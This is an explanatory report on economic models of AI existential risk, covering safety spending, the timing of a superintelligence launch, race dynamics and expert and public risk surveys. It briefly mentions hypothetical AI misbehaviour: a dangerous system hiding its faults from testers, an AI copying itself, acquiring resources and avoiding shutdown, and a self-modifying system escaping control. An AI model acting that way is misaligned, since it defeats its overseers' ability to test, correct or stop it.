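Jones supports his large numbers by pointing to the pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, he suggests, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. About 1.3 million Americans died despite the sacrifice, and the comparison also leaves out how many more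 would have died without it, which a planner would need to know.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, points out that Covid clearly caused individual deaths and that the costs of fighting it were well defined, while it is much less clear what investing against an AI catastrophe would involve. He suggests climate change as another comparison, since its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete. The United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on preventing climate change.

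Another difference is that people who stayed at home in 2020 mainly protected themselves and their households, while a country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, therefore compares AI with asteroids. By her rough estimate, the American programme for deflecting asteroids cost about $3 billion and lowered the chance of one wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million.

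Chevalier considers two possible explanations for low spending on asteroid defence. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or voters may be unable to judge very small probabilities. The low spending is weak evidence that little should be spent, especially since 60 percent of Americans in a poll she cites gave asteroid defence the highest priority for NASA. She accepts Jones's basic conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that governments would make sacrifices on the scale he contemplates.

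### A smaller programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also leave future generations out of their main argument. They think that a democracy cannot base policy on all the people who might otherwise live, because that would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do:

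1. A package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
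5. About 80 percent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

They offer no measurement for the second step. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and say it seems plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Their own best guess is that it would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. At 0.01 points, its benefit would fall to $65 billion, far too little to pass the test.

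AI accounts for at most $10 billion of some $320 billion in itemised costs. Most of the money would go to biological defences, which Shulman and Thornley can justify by the risk of pandemics no worse than Covid-19. Such pandemics occur about once a century, so the argument for biological defences does not depend on predicting anything unprecedented. The argument for AI safety does, but a smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify the smaller sum. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

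Their calculation also uses risks closer in size to those from which the value of a statistical life is estimated. Researchers often derive that value from changes of about 1 in 10,000 in a person's annual risk of death. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in catastrophic risk over ten years changes each American's annual risk by roughly half that amount, whereas Jones applies the same value to a risk of 1 percent.

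### Customers or capability research

Safety research also needs computer chips that a company could use for something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety should be taken from serving customers or from capability research, the work of making AI more powerful. Gan models one company over 18 months, as its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At the start, capability research uses 50 percent of the company's computing power, safety research 5 percent and serving customers 45 percent.

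The starting risk is 75 percent, taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario. A regulator tries to lower it but may not deprive customers of services worth more than about two months' average supply, or delay any advance in capability by more than a year.

In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S), so raising S by 0.69 halves the danger from then on. Gan assumes that half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because the company learns by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

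If the computing power for safety research comes from customers, they lose services, but progress isn't delayed. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, and safety researchers have more time to learn before each dangerous level. But the company also spends longer at each level, which adds risk, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when capability research ends. In Gan's baseline, the loss is smaller if the computing power comes from customers, provided they could use more than 63.5 percent of all computing power once capability research ends. If they could use less, capability research should contribute too.

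Raising safety's share of computing power to a constant 14.8 percent, by taking it from serving customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. A schedule that starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and then tapers off lowers it to 51 percent. This schedule does better because early knowledge reduces all the danger that follows, and because customers lose less while the models are still weak. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the 51 percent figure by less than one percentage point.

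Which source is cheaper depends on the company's starting point. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent of computing power, it is the cheaper source no matter how much customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64 percent.

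Much of the fall in risk from 75 to 51 percent, which Gan presents as the consequence of a scenario, follows from one earlier judgement. In the same scenario, the risk falls to 40 percent under a strict safety regime. Gan treats that fall as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates from it how productive safety research must be. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the tapering schedule would end at 58 percent instead of 51, and if the pause lowered it to 30 percent, the schedule would end at 43 percent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the AI reaches its final level. If the danger continues instead, a constant safety share with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

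### What another dollar buys

Nobody has measured how much risk an additional dollar removes, so Jones, Shulman and Thornley, and Gan all had to assume it. There is better evidence for asteroid defence. In 2022 NASA changed a harmless asteroid's path by striking it, which showed that the method can work. AI researchers can test whether a technique makes a model behave better, but no experiment connects the result to the probability of a catastrophe. Gan proposes measuring how far particular safety work reduces the assessed danger, instead of counting publications or test tasks, but this would still require someone to assess the danger.

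What people would pay for safety differs from what they should spend on it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society would give up 70 percent or more of its yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction entirely, but no available measure would do that.

Money for AI safety also has an opportunity cost. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, which discusses Jones's paper, noted that recommended charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, or one two-thousandth of the American value of a statistical life. A programme can therefore pass a cost-benefit test based on the official value and still save far fewer lives than the same money would elsewhere. The post's author replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use official values and count American lives.

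The field also probably could not use such sums. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones says that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP on safety, or more than $310 billion a year. Lashkari puts all American investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP, so safety would have to absorb as much money as the rest of the industry. Shulman and Thornley's budget for AI averages at most $1 billion a year. In Jones's model, a dollar is as effective in the first year as in the tenth, which ignores the time it takes to train researchers or build laboratories.

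A safety measure can also achieve less when others are already in place. Shulman and Thornley give the example of two measures against engineered pathogens, each of which would halve the risk. If the risk starts at 1 percent, the first measure removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25. Shulman and Thornley expect returns to diminish steeply once governments have paid for the best measures.

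Safety research could spend more on computing power than on salaries. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gan. At that rate, devoting 14.8 percent of it to safety would cost about $3.3 billion a year. Even if several companies each spent that much, the total would be far below $310 billion.

Slowing AI down could cost far more, because the country would pay in lost output, as it did during the pandemic, without having to hire anyone. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect AI development. Jones's 2025 model cannot estimate the cost of that effect because it takes income growth as given. In his 2024 model, the choice is how far to develop AI.

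## Economic models of how long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two very different answers to how much delay safety is worth. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live. By his most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling other galaxies loses over 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a million-year delay would use up very little of the time available to settle them, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

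In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and if superintelligence went well, it might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette. The patient might get a better surgeon by waiting, but could die before then.

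Extinction risk can be weighed against delay by counting expected deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At the ordinary rate of 62 million deaths a year, the same number of people die in about 15 months. If superintelligence would eventually prevent all these ordinary deaths, reducing the risk by one point is worth a delay of about 15 months, or about 30 months if it would prevent only half of them.

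### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

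(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI adds only 20 years of life, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest tolerable risk falls to about 33 percent. Bostrom includes this case, which might arise if ageing proves hard to reverse.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If one person in a hundred lived for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the tolerable risk about 25 percent. The other 99 percent of people would face that risk without living any longer.

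The acceptable risk also depends on age. Suppose AI adds 20 years to every life. Someone with 10 years left gains from a launch if the risk is below 67 percent, but someone with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25 percent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and expects the best launch date to be earlier for people who are old, sick or poor than for people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually mean launching sooner.

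### How the best delay depends on safety progress

A launch can also be postponed while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's next model, 2.5 percent of the people alive today die each year before the launch, which corresponds to 40 remaining years. Call this rate m₀, and the much lower rate after a successful launch m₁. The risk of catastrophe falls continuously at a rate r as safety research advances. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

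p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

At that point, the gain in safety from waiting a little longer equals the loss from deaths in the meantime. The formula gives the waits in this table, in years.

| Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 32% | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
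| 10% | 19% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The annual falls in risk are relative, so a 5 percent fall takes a risk of 50 percent to 47.5 percent after one year. The best wait is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast and waiting achieves little if it improves very slowly. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, a decade of delay lowers a 50 percent risk only to 45 percent, and more than a fifth of the people alive at the start die in the meantime.

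If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and progress cuts the remaining risk by 5 percent a year, the model's best wait before launch is 8.8 years. The risk is then 32 percent, and the average person can expect 774 more years of life, against 700 from an immediate launch. Waiting 40 years would lower the risk to about 6 percent, but most people alive today would die before the launch, and the average would fall to about 507 years. One critic of the paper found it telling that the model's best moment to launch can leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

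The assumption of constant mortality overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8 percent of the world's population, below the assumed 2.5 percent, because most people are far from old age. With the lower rate, the launch in this example should wait almost 28 years, until the risk has fallen to about 12 percent. Mortality among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best wait is between 9 and 28 years.

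Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits that arrive later, also lengthens the wait, because most of the extra years of life lie centuries ahead. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 8.8-year wait grows to about 15 years. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Bostrom points out that the effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, since an impatient person wants the better life soon.

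The critic who objected to the one-in-three chance also worried that people who reran the model every year would postpone the launch forever. This doesn't happen in the model, because the risk falls during the year and the remaining wait shrinks from 8.8 years to 7.8. Bostrom describes a more realistic way it could happen, in which the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, so they and their successors always prefer to wait.

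### Why a late pause may be worth more

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers, who until then can study only weaker systems and theories, can then examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

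An invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, then falls at an annual rate of 90 percent for three months, 50 percent for the following year and 5 percent after that. A pause of 15 months lowers the risk to 5.6 percent, and by the formula above, waiting any longer would do more harm than good. If the risk instead fell at the slower pace of earlier research, 5 percent a year, the same pause would lower it only to 18.8 percent.

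In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at this stage lasts months or a few years. In some, speeding up the earlier work is also worthwhile because it brings the productive period sooner. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he assumes the burst of progress, and nobody can measure it in advance. Access to the real system would help testers less if the system were dangerous and could hide its faults from them.

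A pause can also provide information. In another version of the model, the developers do not know how dangerous their system is. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The best policy is to launch after enough passes and keep working after failures, rather than to set a fixed date. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

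The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion about learning. In their model, a new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it cannot go back to the old one. Society learns about the danger over time, so it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as harm comes to seem less likely. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

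In Bostrom's model, a larger benefit is a reason to launch sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman's result differs partly because the damage in their model grows with the benefit, while Bostrom's worst outcome is always the death of everyone. Adoption in their model is also gradual, so a government could allow AI in some industries and hold it back in others where mistakes would be harder to undo. Bostrom treats deployment as a single event, and says he does so for simplicity.

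He does not derive a policy from his models, because real pauses can go wrong in ways that the formulas leave out:

- A pause that comes too early may look pointless, which makes people less willing to accept a later one.
- An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes with less oversight.
- If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, its end could bring a sudden jump in capability.
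- A temporary halt could become permanent, especially under a worldwide agreement that left no country free to continue.

### Objections to counting only existing people

The best-known objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. The critic who worried about endless postponement pointed out that killing 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would then leave an average of 42 years per person, more than the present 40. Hardly anyone would accept that exchange. The critic argued that an all-or-nothing gamble with the same numbers is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because 3 percent of humanity could rebuild, while extinction would be permanent.

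Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure marks where life expectancy stops rising and was never meant as an acceptable risk. The simple model ignores how gains and losses are distributed, and his later models correct for some of its omissions. He also thought that deliberately killing people might differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even with the same expected outcomes, and that some people object to very unequal results even when everyone had the same chance. The critic answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. Bostrom explained what the calculation was for, but he also accepted that higher average life expectancy doesn't make a launch permissible.

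Other critics objected that existing people care about more than their own lifespans, and also want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue. Bostrom answered that many people also want their parents to live longer, which favours speed. He does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible mixed view. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

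Even modest concern for the future lengthens the wait. The critic who pointed out the footnote also modified the model to cover people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a 50 percent starting risk and 5 percent progress a year, they would wait about 22 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would be about 16 percent instead of 32.

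The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company or government that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who do not want to live for centuries. Several critics added that some outcomes would be worse than death. A few people might control the AI and use it to oppress everyone else permanently, and a model that gives every failure a value of zero cannot represent such an outcome.

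There may also be safer ways to extend life than superintelligence. Bostrom calculates what would happen if mortality fell without it, but critics wanted him to estimate how likely that is and include the estimate in his main result. In his own example, if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, a delay of 50 years would lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than 10 years does now. More research on ageing, including research that uses specialised AI, would therefore reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting.

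### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare a world in which the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over all important decisions and growth rises to 30 percent, but the takeover might immediately cause human extinction. In their baseline, a planner acting for humanity should accept the takeover only if the probability of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

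Their result depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They measure satisfaction from consumption C as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where a higher θ means that each further increase in consumption adds less. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and satisfaction can rise without limit. At θ = 1.5, their baseline, it can never exceed 2. Their published figures imply that people today are already at about 99.5 percent of that ceiling. However rich AI made everyone, it could add only about half a percent to their satisfaction, while extinction would take away all of it.

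The assumed distance from the ceiling matters as much as the curve. The formula measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and the published results fit only if people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so survival would cost about $1.20 a year. If people consumed 47 times the minimum, the tolerable risk would be about 9 percent, which is still far below 97 percent but more than 30 times the published baseline.

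This table compares the highest immediate extinction risk that each set of assumptions allows. The first four results follow from Bostrom's formulas, weighting every year lived equally before any discounting. Growiec and Prettner report the last two.

| Benefit if AI goes well | Value of extra consumption | Discount rate | Highest tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Not included | None | 97% |
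| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Not included | 3% | 44% |
| 60 years of life instead of 40 | Not included | None | 33% |
| 60 years of life instead of 40 | Not included | 3% | 15% |
| 30% growth instead of 1.75% | No upper limit (θ = 1) | 3% | 45% |
| 30% growth instead of 1.75% | Upper limit (θ = 1.5) | 3% | 0.28% |

Discounting more than halves Bostrom's 97 percent because it reduces the value of distant centuries. It has a similar effect in Growiec and Prettner's model. At θ = 1, their planner would accept an immediate risk of 69 percent with a discount rate of 1 percent, but only 34 percent with a rate of 5 percent. The effect reverses if extinction is certain but comes later, because a patient planner cares more about the distant loss. In the baseline with θ = 1.5, the planner would accept AI that was certain to end humanity only if the end came at least 196 years after the takeover.

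Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns, but to years of life instead of consumption. He uses a much gentler curve, taken from research on how people value longer lives. This lowers the 44 percent in the table to about 35 percent, so most of the gap between the two papers remains.

The rest of the gap comes from longer lives. AI does not extend anyone's life in Growiec and Prettner's model, but it can in Jones's 2024 model. Jones has a planner choose how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. When AI only makes people richer, the choice depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. When AI also reduces mortality, the planner accepts a much larger total risk.

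A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose people are so rich that each additional year of life is valuable to them, but further consumption adds nothing to their satisfaction. If mortality and the discount rate are both 1 percent a year, their remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years at full satisfaction. If AI halves mortality, their remaining life is worth 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. Gambling on the longer life is worthwhile as long as the risk of immediate death is below 25 percent.

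This calculation counts only people who are already alive. If a planner cares about humanity as a whole and treats a newborn as a replacement for someone who dies, extending the lives of people already living adds much less. Growiec and Prettner agree that if AI could reduce other threats to humanity's survival, this would favour taking the gamble. But they think those threats are far smaller than the danger from AI itself, and note that AI could also increase them, for instance by designing pathogens.

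Growiec and Prettner estimate that, if θ = 1, society would give up 70 percent or more of its consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, it would give up 87.5 percent every year, forever. Yet under the same assumptions, the planner would accept a 45 percent risk rather than go without AI. These results are consistent because the economy grows by 30 percent a year, so after about seven years the remaining 12.5 percent would be as large as total consumption was at the start. The 87.5 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much a country with ordinary growth should spend, a question Jones addressed in 2025.

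### Rivals who share the catastrophe

All these calculations assume that someone can choose the date. In the simplest pause Bostrom considers, the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to work on safety. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, which may be much shorter than the best pause.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race between two companies, each of which deploys too early because it ignores the other's losses. If the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each company 100, a company deploys once the risk falls below about 15 percent, while a planner who counts both companies' losses waits until it falls below 9 percent. If safety research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, the planner waits more than five years longer than the companies do.

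A company that expects its rival to deploy has little reason to hold back. If the rival's system fails, both are ruined anyway, and if it succeeds, the company that waited loses the prize. Waiting makes sense only if it changes what the rival does or leaves time to make the first system safer. Bostrom suggests an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a limited period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

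## What experts, forecasters and the public say

Models of how much to spend and how long to wait need a starting probability of catastrophe, and Jones supported his with surveys of AI researchers. Published estimates range from 0 to 100 percent, partly because people disagree and partly because they answered different questions.

### AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals answered. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group worded this question four ways. The median answer was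 5 percent for three of the wordings and 10 percent for the other.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, 1,580 of them from people who qualified. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median had risen to 10 percent and the average was 18.3 percent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. Hanania concludes that laypeople can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there is no consensus here for them to trust.

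The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but opinion may have changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few people change their answers. Across three versions of the question in the later survey, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If two in every hundred respondents had chosen 5 percent instead, the median would have fallen below 10.

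Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In 2016 the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The date became 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the researchers' answer was 2098. That is 56 years later than the 2042 forecast, a much larger difference than the 19 years by which the first forecast shifted over eight years of AI progress.

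Only about 10 percent of the invited researchers replied to the latest survey, and about 15 percent to the one before. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues checked for such bias, but they could compare only what they knew about the people who didn't reply, which didn't include how worried those people were. By a crude calculation, if everyone who did not reply in 2024 put the risk at zero, the average for all the invited researchers would still be about 1.8 percent. The sample may also miss some of the most worried people, because frontier developers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

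Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey's framing promotes the idea of extinction. Some evidence suggests that researchers seldom raise the subject unprompted. In a separate study mentioned in Portfolio, more than 4,000 AI researchers described their concerns in their own words, and only 3 percent named existential risk as the main one. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 percent saw the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, as a substantial or extreme concern, against 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A researcher can think a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening and still worry mostly about other things.

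The risk estimates do not translate into agreement about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. They agreed much more about research, with 72 percent wanting more work on AI safety.

### Forecasters and risk specialists

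The Forecasting Research Institute obtained much lower figures in its 2022 forecasting tournament. For months, specialists in AI and other dangers exchanged arguments with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster gave AI about a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it about 3 percent. The question was narrower than the one AI Impacts asked, because it had a deadline and left out disempowerment.

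Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been resolved, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Their estimates of the danger may also have been too low, by an amount that depends on how closely they think danger is linked to progress.

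The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its current expert panel's forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Someone who finds the two scenarios equally likely would therefore put the chance at about 6 percent. If fast progress also multiplied the superforecasters' 0.38 percent by five, their estimate would still be under 2 percent. This rough comparison suggests that underestimating progress can explain only part of the gap between them and the AI researchers.

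The two groups nearly agree about smaller disasters. In the same survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 percent and the median expert at 62 percent. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031, which implies about a 15 percent chance of such an event within five years.

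A panel of risk specialists gave a similar figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts, nearly all with at least two years of work on AI risk. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they estimated that, without further safeguards, there is a 10 percent chance within five years of an AI disaster that kills more than a million people or costs over $100 billion. The panel probably leans towards concern, because people who expect AI to be harmless seldom make a career of studying its risks. Only nine panel members reported working for a frontier developer.

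Some employees of those companies have published their own estimates, especially after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a probability of extinction above 10 percent within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent but didn't specify a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. These people chose to share their opinions, so a typical employee may think differently.

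### Why argument moves so few people

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risk from AI. It brought together 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For about two months they read each other's arguments, debated, and revised their estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

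Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought that AI would probably become more capable than people this century, and their estimates of the risk were closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a median 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how quickly the world can change and how hard it would be to kill or disempower everyone.

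The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by independent testers that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimates, and its absence would lower those of the concerned group. Yet on average, they expected that knowing the result would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

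Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the same dispute by using language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme, from 2018 to 2026. Two models separately broke each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third checked both versions against the source and decided the final one. Each premise belonged to one of five types: a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement. Three-quarters of the arguments had premises that the speakers left unstated, which the models filled in.

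They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, sometimes from guests who had never met, and looked for points where the two contradicted each other. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep pace, while Yampolskiy thinks a self-modifying system will escape control and there will be no second chance.

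The table shows the percentage of basic disagreements that were of each type. The numbers in brackets are the percentages expected if speakers had disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it. The remaining disagreements were about definitions.

| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Present facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40 (29) | 26 (11) | 19 (39) | 11 (17) |
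| Jobs | 38 (29) | 48 (19) | 8 (34) | 7 (16) |
| Human relationships | 42 (24) | 11 (12) | 7 (34) | 33 (26) |

Two-thirds of the basic disagreements about existential risk concern causes or forecasts. Disagreements about values make up a larger share of the debate about AI companions, where some speakers accept that a chatbot reduces loneliness but deny that it can replace a friend. The analysis covers few arguments about companions, so this difference could be due to chance.

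An obvious objection is that people leave their values unsaid. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unspoken premises, and that a months-long collaboration between opposing experts also found little moral conflict. The first reply depends on how well language models guess what a speaker meant, although two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. The corpus is also limited to guests chosen by one host. Many are scientists and engineers, who may be more inclined than other people to argue about mechanisms. If the finding holds more widely, experiments could narrow the dispute over causes. The forecasts will take longer to test, and the 2023 study suggests that little of the evidence will be available before 2030.

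### What the public worries about

Many Americans say they fear AI. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it likely that people would lose control of it.

The research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, on the Ukrainian site Irtafax, between 55 and 65 percent in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and an average of 12 percent said it almost certainly would. The interviews took place within a week of Coxon's resignation, and news coverage of the subject at the time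 may have partly influenced the answers.

Few Americans rank AI above all other issues. Gallup regularly asks them to name the most important problem facing the country. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that about half a percent name AI or the advance of computers and technology, or about five people in a sample of 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of those five have something mundane in mind, such as a data centre near their home.

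Americans rank other issues far ahead of AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about a third named politics and government as the country's top problem, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026). Before the 2026 midterm elections, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

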